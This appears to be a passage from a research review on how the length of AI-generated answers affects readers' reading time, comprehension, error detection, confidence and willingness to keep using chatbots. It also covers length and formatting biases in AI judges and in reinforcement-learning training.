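AI judges vary as well. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five of them 50 pairs of answers in which one version was about 2.8 times as long but no better, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer version minus the share in which it picked the shorter:

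| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama, for which the two effects were about equal. All the judges but GPT-4o strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. In a small test, two people chose the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time. A system trained on such judges' ratings could learn to produce lists that its readers care little about.

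*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. All 21 judges in its test had a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. The results may differ because Soumik built pairs of answers that differed almost only in length, while ordinary answers also differ in quality, which gives a judge a better basis for choosing. *Reliability without Validity* uses a single rubric and does not claim that the bias has disappeared.

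Training can still inflate length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward that accounted for length kept the average at 1,178 while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This gain was at least comparable to the gain from standard training, so the extra tokens added little or nothing to the benchmark score.

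In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder correction, subtracting points for every token while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. The researchers explain that raters' choices correlate with several superficial features. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, training can push harder on the others, such as sounding certain. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out.

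### The case for longer answers

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias. Singhal and colleagues make this point about their own results. Soumik tested it with 25 more pairs, in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time, including the two that had shown no preference for padded answers.

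Developers also have a reason to cover several needs at once, since they rarely know who is reading. Suppose many people ask whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. Forty per cent want only a yes or no with a reason, which takes 50 words. The other 60 per cent also want to know about doses, alternatives or warning signs, and an answer covering everything takes 200 words. At 240 words a minute, the extra 150 words take about 38 seconds to read. If the 60 per cent get the short answer, they have to ask again. If asking again takes *t* seconds, the short answer adds an average of 0.6*t* seconds per person, so the long answer saves time overall when *t* is more than about 63 seconds.

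This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that longer answers went with fewer repeated prompts. But the average combines readers who save time with readers who lose it. The 40 per cent who wanted a yes or no lose 38 seconds if they read to the end, and they can stop early only if they can tell that the rest is optional. The calculation also assumes that people find what they need in the longer text.

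### Choosing an answer and using one

Raters may also want something different from an answer than the people who will use it. A rater comparing a half-page summary of a patient's record with a two-page one can immediately see that the shorter one leaves out the vaccinations, which a doctor who had only that summary would not miss. Each additional fact looks like an advantage to the rater, who does not have to find the patient's kidney result quickly or use it to choose a drug.

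The rater also isn't under the time pressure of a doctor with a patient waiting. In the earlier example, the long answer takes 125 seconds to read and the short one 50. If the rater prefers the long answer, the reward model learns to score it higher, but the rating doesn't show how the extra 75 seconds would affect someone else. A rater with time to spare could reasonably choose the two-page summary even if a doctor with five minutes could reasonably want the half-page one.

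Live use can reveal drawbacks that such comparisons miss. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened one model's default thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That change reduced waiting, but reading a response also takes users' time.

A developer could find out what length such a reader needs by giving raters a task and a deadline, showing each of them only one answer, and scoring their decisions. This would cost much more than collecting preferences, because each rater would have to do the task itself.

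### What developers say and offer

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, lists reasons for both longer and shorter answers. A model should be thorough, detailed and educational, take on laborious tasks without complaint, and produce complete work that the user can use immediately. It should also avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and costs developers money when they pay by the token.

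OpenAI's Model Spec recommends longer answers for complicated topics, step-by-step advice and sensitive matters, and shorter ones for simple factual questions and casual chat. A model asked for the capital of France should answer that it is Paris, without adding a paragraph on the country's history and cuisine. When reasons are appropriate, the model should give them after the direct answer. OpenAI's summary of the main changes in its August 2026 revision does not mention length.

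OpenAI repeatedly adjusted how much its models write and in what order in 2026, according to its release notes. In February, it said an update to the model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations would put the most important information first more reliably. In March, it cut unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback, and in May it said another update would produce "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The notes include no measurements, so they show that OpenAI saw a problem but not how common it was or how much the updates reduced it.

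Changing length can have side effects in deployed systems too. OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model to improve the length of responses, then withdrew it less than a week later, in June 2025, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The company did not explain the connection.

Newer models still tend to write at length. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, says GPT-6 Astra tends "toward detailed, formatted responses" with lists and tables that make them easier to scan. For applications that need something else, the guide suggests instructing the model, for example, to state the main point early and to use lists only for material that suits them.

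OpenAI also lets developers set the verbosity of its GPT-5 models to low, medium (the default) or high. The setting influences how much detail an answer includes but does not limit its length. Developers can separately cap the number of tokens, which guarantees a maximum length but may cut an answer off partway.

Whoever builds the application mostly decides how to set these controls. The doctor may never see a verbosity setting, because the hospital's software supplier has chosen one for every user and every patient. A lower setting would probably give her less to read. But in Kim and Kim's tests, shorter answers were not reliably more selective, so a half-page summary could still mention the broken wrist and omit the kidney result.

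## How output length affects understanding and the detection of errors

Suppose the doctor's two-page summary correctly lists the fall in the patient's kidney function, but its last line wrongly describes ibuprofen as safe for him. The summary's length could affect how long the doctor takes to read it, how much she understands, whether she notices the contradiction, and how confident she feels about her decision. These outcomes don't always improve or worsen together. She could read slowly but understand everything, or understand every sentence but still miss the contradiction.

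### Reading time

Extra text takes longer to read, but how much longer depends on what it contains. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this before chatbots were common, using lists of rules that explained a computer's recommendations. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens liked in which circumstances, or which medicines suited their symptoms, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether it would still suit the alien if one circumstance changed.

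People took 8 or 9 seconds longer with a ten-line list of rules than with a two-line list, or about 1 second per extra line. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring condition had its own name, which they had to look up, than when the rules spelled it out each time. Abbreviations such as "eGFR" may slow readers in the same way.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, although people rated longer lists as harder to use. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and suspect that any effect of complexity therefore showed up in response time instead. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results leave out many of the people whom the rules confused most.

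Readers with no time limit may therefore spend more time on a longer text without losing accuracy. The doctor has a patient waiting, so she would have to skim a much longer summary or leave part of it unread.

Fast reading may also mean that people have seen nothing to doubt in a wrong answer. In one part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people saw AI answers to factual questions without explanations or sources. They spent an average of 0.89 minutes on a question when the AI was wrong and 1.05 minutes when it was right, and they agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong (78 per cent against 67 per cent). The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's errors often looked plausible.

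### Comprehension

Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, analysed conversations between undergraduates and an AI tutor, based on GPT-4o mini, that helped them with programming assignments. Among 152 students, they found 1,718 cases in which a student showed confusion by repeating a question or an error, and examined what the student wrote after the tutor's next reply. The tutor's replies in these cases averaged 442 words, or nearly two minutes of reading.

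The table shows how three features of a reply changed the odds of each outcome in the student's next message. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Feature of the tutor's reply | Odds of understanding | Odds of renewed confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 100 words | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.89) | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.19) |
| An analogy, comparison or example | 2.08 (1.23 to 3.51) | 0.52 (0.27 to 1.00) |
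| Sympathy or encouragement | 1.03 (0.63 to 1.67) | 1.16 (0.81 to 1.68) |

After the shortest quarter of replies, 16.2 per cent of students showed understanding and 20.8 per cent were confused again. After the longest quarter, 6.1 per cent showed understanding and 30.1 per cent were confused again.

Sharmin and colleagues call analogies, comparisons and examples "concrete elaboration". These make a reply longer, but at face value they help understanding more than the extra length hurts it. If an example takes 50 words, the odds of understanding change by a factor of 2.08 for the example and about 0.89 for the extra length, for a net factor of 1.86. This estimate is imprecise because only 90 of the 1,718 replies contained any concrete elaboration, and only about 19 of those led to signs of understanding.

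The researchers used a language model to label the students' messages for confusion and understanding, and did not test the students. The model's labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 150. But "understanding" included moving on to a new topic without further signs of confusion, so a student who gave up on one problem and started another could count as having understood it. This flaw probably does not explain the result for length, because if long replies made more students give up in this way, those replies would look better than they were.

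Difficulty is a more serious problem, since a deep misunderstanding may both lead to a longer reply and be harder to clear up. Suppose half of the students have a minor confusion, get 350-word replies and show understanding 14 per cent of the time. The other half have a deeper confusion, get 530-word replies and show understanding 10 per cent of the time. Even if length had no effect, each extra 100 words would appear to multiply the odds of understanding by 0.81, almost exactly what Sharmin and colleagues found. They compared replies whose length they had not controlled and did not measure how serious each confusion was, so their results cannot show that shorter replies would have helped.

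This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that longer answers were associated with fewer repeated questions. Most people in the conversations they studied were asking something for the first time, whereas the students had already failed to follow one explanation. A different kind of explanation may help the students more than a longer one.

Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who had to find faults in an AI system's step-by-step reasoning, said the reasoning was too long, repetitive and badly organised. They wanted shorter formats that highlighted the main assumptions. Their comments suggest that they felt overloaded, but do not show that length reduced their understanding.

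### Error detection

To catch the mistake in the doctor's summary, a reader has to compare the last line with what came before it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar task. The participants were 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. Each received 15 problems adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One problem asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. GPT-5 had written an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for every problem, and the researchers made seven of the conclusions wrong but left the reasoning intact. Participants judged whether each output was correct.

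The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers sorted them into short, medium and long thirds and used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged each kind correctly:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 25% (13 to 42) | 54% (36 to 71) | 31% (17 to 49) |
| AI right | 72% (53 to 85) | 81% (72 to 88) | 80% (54 to 93) |

When the AI was wrong, people judged its short and long outputs correctly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to accept whatever it concluded. They accepted about three-quarters of the short outputs that were wrong and a slightly smaller share of those that were right, so they did not distinguish between the two. They did much better with medium outputs, accepting 81 per cent of the right ones, but they still accepted 46 per cent of the wrong ones.

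Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium outputs would do best, because in an earlier study of note-taking a moderate amount of AI help led to the best test results. This makes the pattern more credible than if they had noticed it only afterwards. However, the intervals are wide. A rough calculation from them suggests that if length made no difference, a gap as large as the one between medium and short outputs would arise about 2 per cent of the time, and one as large as that between medium and long outputs about 7 per cent. The evidence that long outputs were worse than medium ones therefore falls short of the usual 5 per cent standard.

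A bigger weakness of the design is that each problem came with an output of only one length, so the effect of length could not be cleanly separated from the difficulty of the problem. There were only seven faulty outputs across the three length groups, which leaves two or three in a typical group. If the medium group had two, and 80 per cent of people caught one while 28 per cent caught the other, the average would be 54 per cent. One unusually obvious contradiction could therefore produce the whole advantage. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between problems, but there were too few in each group for this correction to be reliable. The model did not allow for differences between participants, although each of them made 15 judgments.

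Even the "long" outputs were short. The longest would take about 38 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and it was less than a sixth as long as the doctor's summary. The median output had 70 words, so outputs in the medium group were close to that length. The researchers set no deadline and did not record reading time. The results therefore provide little evidence about overload, and they would not justify a rule that AI answers should have about 70 words.

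The participants' written comments point to a cause other than length. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others apparently trusted the reasoning and accepted the conclusion without checking that the two matched. Friedman and colleagues suggest that showing the conclusion separately from the reasoning might make such a mismatch easier to see, whatever the length of the output.

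### How a visible explanation can hide a mistake

An older and much larger set of experiments found that extra information can distract people from an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, published at a major conference in 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

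A model for predicting apartment prices added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the rest of the United States, and had the same result.

The third experiment found no such difference. Participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look more closely at the odd apartment. The fourth experiment did not include this step, and people who saw the formula again did worse. Some participants also saw a message that pointed out the apartment's unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference.

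An explanation can help people understand a model and also make them worse at detecting its errors. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting what the model would do, but seeing the formula made people less likely to notice when the model was badly wrong. Similarly, a doctor who sees exactly how an AI system weighed a patient's age, weight and blood pressure might overlook an unusual test result.

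Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. The effect of the warning message fits that explanation, but only loosely, because the fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula and had no time limit. Two numbers are well within the capacity of working memory. Distraction seems a better description, since the formula drew attention to the model and away from the apartment. The case for overload is stronger with the eight-fact formula. In the first two experiments, the people who saw it were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards.

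### Newer tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models have mostly compared kinds of explanation, which differ in content as well as length. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to check GPT-5's answers to arithmetic, general knowledge and logic problems. Each person saw six formats, some with a planted error and some without.

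| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Reasoning chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

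Plain reasoning worked much better than a direct answer, which counts against the idea that less text is better. Readers need to see a faulty step to locate it. Adding a plan or a template didn't help further. The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors, so preference was a poor guide to usefulness, as it was when raters preferred longer answers.

These percentages come from at most 50 judgments per format on this task, divided between correct and faulty versions, so the difference between 7.7 and 19.2 per cent is about three false alarms. The larger differences in locating errors are more convincing. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the formats differed in length, wording and detail, so the results do not show which of these mattered.

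People can sometimes judge an answer correctly even when the reasoning is long. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who saw a model's raw reasoning judged its answers correctly in 17 of 18 cases, as often as people with one of two visual overviews and slightly more often than people with the other. The researchers attribute this to easy questions with clear answers. When people can check an answer directly, they have little need for the explanation, so its length matters less.

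Some errors are hard to spot however long the output is. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested several kinds of flaw in AI reasoning and found that people had the most trouble detecting omissions. They also tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, whether or not it was sound. This is a problem for shorter summaries, which may leave out the evidence a reader needs to catch other errors. For example, if a summary omits a kidney test result to save space, a doctor can't use that result to spot a faulty conclusion.

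### Confidence

Length can also change how much people trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI system's answers were correct (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which much stronger models have since replaced. Some questions were multiple-choice, in subjects such as physics and history, and others were short trivia questions.

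Of the 301 participants, 179 saw explanations that varied in both length and certainty. Each explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. Bayes factors do not measure how large the difference is.

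| Comparison | Result | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence: long or short explanation | Higher with long | 25 |
| Confidence: short explanation or none | Higher with short | More than 100 |
| Telling right answers from wrong: long explanation or none | 0.54 or 0.57 | 0.23 |

The scores in the last row are the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People did slightly worse with long explanations than with none, but the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data are about four times as likely if there is no real difference as if there is one. Long explanations therefore made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were right.

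People in this experiment treated a long explanation as a sign that the answer was right, although it was not. Steyvers and colleagues call this a length bias and suspect that people were reading superficially. It can be reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons, since an expert who can explain a diagnosis is usually a safer guide than one who cannot. But here the model chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation for it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

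With the models' ordinary explanations, people already overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right, so more confidence was not an improvement. They also scored only about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

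Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low-probability answer. In those cases, people's scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. A few accurate words about certainty helped people judge when to doubt the AI more than 50 or 100 words of explanation did, but did not help them choose better answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions.

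A later experiment with newer models tested a different kind of extra text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems, half of them with wrong AI answers. The participants were split into five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The first two columns below are derived from the accuracy figures in the paper.

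| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. People who saw arguments for and against the answer also had more text to read, but they accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group. So an explanation's content seems to matter at least as much as its length.

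The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, which is better than the researchers' description of it as "persuasive but not informative" suggests. People also rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, so they could go along with an explanation without finding it useful. However, each group had about 200 judgments, so even the overall difference between 54 and 60 per cent could easily be due to chance.

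### What confidence does to the argument

The four-step argument assumes that excess text affects willingness only through comprehension. But longer outputs can also raise confidence, and people may be more willing to use a system they trust. The two effects pull in opposite directions:

*Total effect on willingness* = *effect through comprehension* + *effect through confidence*

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that excess text lowers comprehension by 0.4 and each unit of comprehension raises willingness by 0.4. The effect on willingness through comprehension is then −0.16. If the same text raises confidence by 0.3 and each unit of confidence raises willingness by 0.5, the effect through confidence is +0.15. The total effect is −0.01, so a survey would show almost no link between length and willingness even though readers understood much less.

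These numbers are only illustrative, and participants in the experiments above did not have to decide whether to keep using a system. The possibility still matters because the readers most at risk may also be the least likely to complain.

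## Whether overload makes people want to stop using a system

Longer text can tire readers, making them less willing to use a system, but it can also raise their confidence, making them more willing. To find the net effect, researchers have to vary the length and ask people about using the system in the future. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with customer-service chatbots in *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*.

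### A faulty recorder and four chatbots

The participants came to a laboratory at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, China. Each received a faulty voice recorder, imagined having bought it two weeks earlier, and reported the problem to a shop's after-sales chatbot. They used the chatbot for at least four minutes while equipment tracked their eye movements, then filled in a questionnaire. The researchers excluded 8 of the 150 participants for reasons such as guessing the study's purpose, which left 142.

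Chance decided which of four chatbots each person got. All four led to the same outcome, but their scripts differed in length and in what the researchers call information volume:

| | High information volume | Low information volume |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2,004 words, 7.3 bits | 1,822 words, 6.8 bits |
| Short | 1,212 words, 7.1 bits | 493 words, 6.1 bits |

The word counts appear to cover each chatbot's whole script, not a single reply. At 240 words a minute, the longest script would take more than eight minutes to read and the shortest about two. These times are rough because the participants read Chinese.

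The figures in bits measure entropy, which is how unpredictable a noun or verb picked at random from the script would be:

*Entropy* = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)

Here *p* is one word's share of all the nouns and verbs. A text that uses four such words equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that uses eight has 3 bits. An entropy of 7.3 bits corresponds to about 158 equally common words, and 6.1 bits to about 69. Entropy therefore measures how varied the vocabulary is and, like lexical diversity, is a poor guide to how many facts a script contains.

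The experiment mainly tested padding, not the extra facts and reasons that AI answers often contain, because the extra text in the longer versions was of little use to a customer with a broken recorder. In the published openings, the shortest chatbot asks about the problem, mentions strict quality control and offers to start troubleshooting. The long, low-volume chatbot adds apologies, thanks and assurances of sympathy. The long, high-volume one explains how the company chooses suppliers and inspects parts, and asks the customer to calm down.

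### From long scripts to the intention to stop

Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate their cognitive load, their social fatigue and their intention to stop using the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. Social fatigue is exhaustion from prolonged or intense social interaction. The concept comes from research on social media. *When Professional Networking Becomes Exhausting* (2026), for example, reports that the intention to stop using LinkedIn correlated at 0.56 with fatigue and at 0.39 with information overload. To measure social fatigue, Wu and colleagues asked people whether they felt mentally exhausted or found it hard to relax after using the chatbot. The same questions could be asked about filling in a tiring form, so it is doubtful that they measure specifically social fatigue.

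Long scripts raised the intention to stop by 1.198 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.768 to 1.628). The average across all participants was 4.0, the neutral midpoint of the scale, so the long scripts moved the average from about 3.4 to about 4.6. That is a large effect for an experiment of this kind, at 0.86 of a standard deviation. But the average response only moved from mild disagreement with statements about stopping to mild agreement, which is weaker than a firm decision to leave.

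The researchers then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect according to the routes by which it might have travelled. Leaving out constants and control variables, and letting *long* be 1 for a long script and 0 for a short one, their model is

*load* = 1.198 × *long*

*fatigue* = 0.798 × *long* + 0.528 × *load*

*intention* = 0.146 × *long* + 0.364 × *load* + 0.431 × *fatigue*

Multiplying the numbers along each route gives its contribution, apart from small differences due to rounding:

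| Route from length to intention | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Through load alone | 1.198 × 0.364 | 0.436 |
| Through fatigue alone | 0.798 × 0.431 | 0.344 |
| Through load, then fatigue | 1.198 × 0.528 × 0.431 | 0.272 |
| All indirect routes | Sum of the above | 1.052 |
| Direct | | 0.146 |
| Total | 1.052 + 0.146 | 1.198 |

The effect of length on load equals the total effect only by coincidence. The paper's figure of 0.780 for the effect of length on fatigue is probably a misprint, since the midpoint of its confidence interval is 0.798, which also produces the published 0.344.

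The total effect is the right test of the hypothesis that long dialogue raises the intention to stop, and its confidence interval is well above zero. Wu and colleagues mistakenly concluded that their data did not support the hypothesis because the direct effect, 0.146, was not statistically significant. The direct effect is only what remains after the model has accounted for load and fatigue. Suppose a long summary makes a doctor late for her next patient only because it takes longer to read. Length has no further effect on her lateness once reading time is taken into account, but the long summary still made her late. Meule's *Contemporary Understanding of Mediation Testing* (2019) described outdated ideas about the method as still highly prevalent among researchers.

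Load and fatigue may not explain the whole effect, even though the direct effect was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −0.221 to 0.512, so the data are compatible with a direct effect of more than 40 per cent of the total.

High information volume raised the intention to stop by a total of 0.530 points. Of this, 0.269 came through load alone, 0.214 through load and then fatigue, and almost none through fatigue alone. The direct effect was 0.054. However, the scripts with more information were also longer, by about 450 words on average, and the two "short" scripts alone differed by 719 words. The long scripts exceeded the short ones by about 1,060 words and raised the intention by 1.198 points. If every extra word had the same effect, 450 words would raise it by

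1.198 × 450 ÷ 1,060 = 0.51 points

That is almost exactly the effect the researchers attributed to information volume. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.059 to 1.002, but length alone could explain the whole result. Wu and colleagues did not publish the average intention for each of the four chatbots, which would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether load and fatigue were the cause

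Because the long scripts were assigned at random, they must have caused the higher intention to stop, apart from the usual statistical uncertainty. Estimates of how much of this effect came through overload or tiredness are much less secure, because those feelings were not randomly assigned.

The scripts' tone is one possible alternative explanation. A chatbot that keeps apologising may irritate a customer who wants a working recorder, and irritated people may give it worse ratings on every question. Suppose long scripts make people one point more annoyed, each point of annoyance adds 1.2 points to both their rating of load and their intention to stop, and load itself has no effect. The long scripts then raise the intention by 1.2 points. If annoyance within each group and the random variation in load ratings both have a standard deviation of one point, a mediation analysis would wrongly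 attribute 0.71 of the 1.2 points to load.

Ratings of cognitive load, fatigue and intention to stop using the chatbot may all partly reflect a general dislike of it. Only one of the questionnaire's four statements about cognitive load concerned mental effort. The others described the chatbot's language as very complex, its replies as very unclear and its handling of the problem as very ineffective. Someone who thinks a chatbot is ineffective has a good reason to stop using it, even if it is easy to read. Ratings of load and fatigue also correlated with each other at 0.65, about as strongly as each did with the intention to stop (0.67 and 0.68).

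Fatigue may also have causes unrelated to length. In *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention*, Zhao and Liu (2026) surveyed 426 people and examined whether cognitive fatigue links worries about misinformation or privacy to the intention to stop using AI.

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid relying on ratings by replacing people's answers about load with eye-tracking data on how often and how long their eyes rested on parts of the text. They say that the mediation results held, but give no figures. The check is less convincing because eye movements also depend on the amount of text. People need to look at more places to read 2,000 words than 500, even if every word is easy. Friedman and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in their experiment on error detection, where longer outputs necessarily took more time and effort to read.

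An experiment could test load more directly by giving everyone the same replies and asking half the participants to remember a seven-digit number while they read. If load makes people want to stop using a system, those remembering the number should want to stop more than the others do. To test the third step of the argument fully, researchers would also have to check what participants understood. Wu and colleagues did not check this, so their results are about people who felt strained, some of whom may have understood every reply.

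The participants were also unusually young and well educated. About 83 per cent were under 30, only two were over 50, and all had a degree or were studying for one. Age had almost no correlation with the intention to stop (0.08), but the study included so few older people that it could hardly have detected a link. Shoppers who find typing difficult, or who have less practice at skimming, might react more strongly to a long script.

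The experiment's outcome was an intention, measured rather loosely. Two of the four statements were about using human customer service in future and taking a break from chatbots before using them again, and people could do either without giving up chatbots. The experiment did record that 81 of the 142 participants clicked a button to ask for a human. If people with long scripts had clicked it more often, that would be better evidence than any rating, but the published results do not include the number for each chatbot.

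### The most dissatisfied participants

After the experiment, Wu and colleagues interviewed 24 people for an average of an hour each. They invited only participants who had asked for a human and had scored at least 5.25 out of 7 on intention to stop. The interviews can therefore suggest why dissatisfied people want to leave, but not how common each reason is among users in general.

Some interviewees complained about length. One said that a chatbot's replies contained so much unnecessary information that the key point was hard to grasp. Another found long replies stressful because reading them took energy. But the researchers had asked everyone how a chatbot's text affected their use of it, so these complaints were at least partly prompted.

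Many of the other complaints were unrelated to length. Interviewees said that chatbots misunderstood them, forgot what they had just said, repeated answers or failed to solve the problem. One objected to shops that made customers use a chatbot before they could reach a person. The researchers sorted the complaints into 15 types, two of which were long dialogue and high information volume. Their map of how the complaints were connected had dissatisfaction at the centre, linked to wasted time and unsolved problems.

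A chatbot that solves a customer's problem in 2,000 words might annoy them less than one that fails in 500. All four chatbots in the experiment led to the same outcome, so the results cannot show how much length matters compared with success.

### Overload in everyday use

People who choose their own chatbot and questions seem to feel less strain. In the German survey by Compensis, respondents rated information overload at 3.74 out of 7 on average, slightly below the midpoint. They rated anger (1.85) and general negative feelings (2.19) much lower, and tended to agree that answers were of adequate length (4.79).

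People who found answers too detailed tended to feel more overloaded (a correlation of 0.44), as did people who found irrelevant details in them (0.41). In a regression, only finding answers too detailed significantly predicted overload. This suggests that even relevant facts can overload people, which Wu and colleagues could not show with their padded scripts.

The survey distinguishes between feeling overloaded and having difficulty processing an answer, and difficulty was more closely related to leaving:

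| | Information overload | Difficulty processing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding answers too detailed | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Negative feelings | (−0.04) | 0.59 |
| Interrupting use | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Switching to another tool | (0.04) | 0.37 |

The figures in brackets are not statistically significant. People who had trouble processing answers were more upset and more inclined to switch tools, but people who felt more overloaded were not. This fits the third step of the argument, which is about readers who struggle to understand. But the evidence is thin, because Compensis calculated more than 70 correlations, and three or four would look significant by chance even if none were real.

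Only 8 of 45 respondents said they had stopped using the system entirely. Twice as many had found some answers too short, so shortening every answer might annoy other users. Frequent users reported slightly more overload than occasional users, although the correlation (0.27) was just short of statistical significance. If overload drove many people away, frequent users would probably report less of it, but they also see more long answers, which could explain the difference.

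Skill may explain part of the link between overload and dissatisfaction. Respondents who considered themselves competent with technology reported fewer negative feelings (a correlation of −0.49). *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* (2026), a study of AI-assisted shopping, found that people rated their decisions higher if they knew more about generative AI and lower if they felt more overloaded. Someone who does not know how to ask for a shorter answer may feel overloaded and also have other reasons to dislike chatbots. Neither study can separate the effects of overload and skill, because both measured everything at one time and neither was an experiment.

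### When a more demanding answer is more welcome

*Fit Matters* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding text that people could use. The researchers asked 464 US residents to imagine preparing for a trip and send a ready-made question to a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. Some received an overview of about 100 words on the destination's culture, food and nature. Others received about 300 words with specifics such as opening hours, prices and addresses. Half of the answers also had pictures: a map for the overview and three photographs for the detailed answer. Participants then wrote a short travel plan and rated the answer.

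Yang and colleagues varied how near the trip was, in either time or distance. In one half of the experiment, people were going to Mexico next week or next year. In the other half, they were leaving next month for either Mexico, which is close to the United States, or Thailand. According to construal-level theory in psychology, people think about near events concretely and distant ones more abstractly. The researchers therefore expected details to suit near trips and overviews to suit far ones.

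| Trip and answer | Cognitive load (0–100) | Ease of use (1–7) | Usefulness (1–7) | Intention to use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, overview | 32.9 | 5.09 | 3.88 | 2.54 |
| Near, detailed | 39.1 | 5.55 | 5.49 | 3.66 |
| Far, overview | 32.5 | 5.62 | 4.48 | 3.11 |
| Far, detailed | 38.3 | 4.93 | 4.74 | 3.08 |

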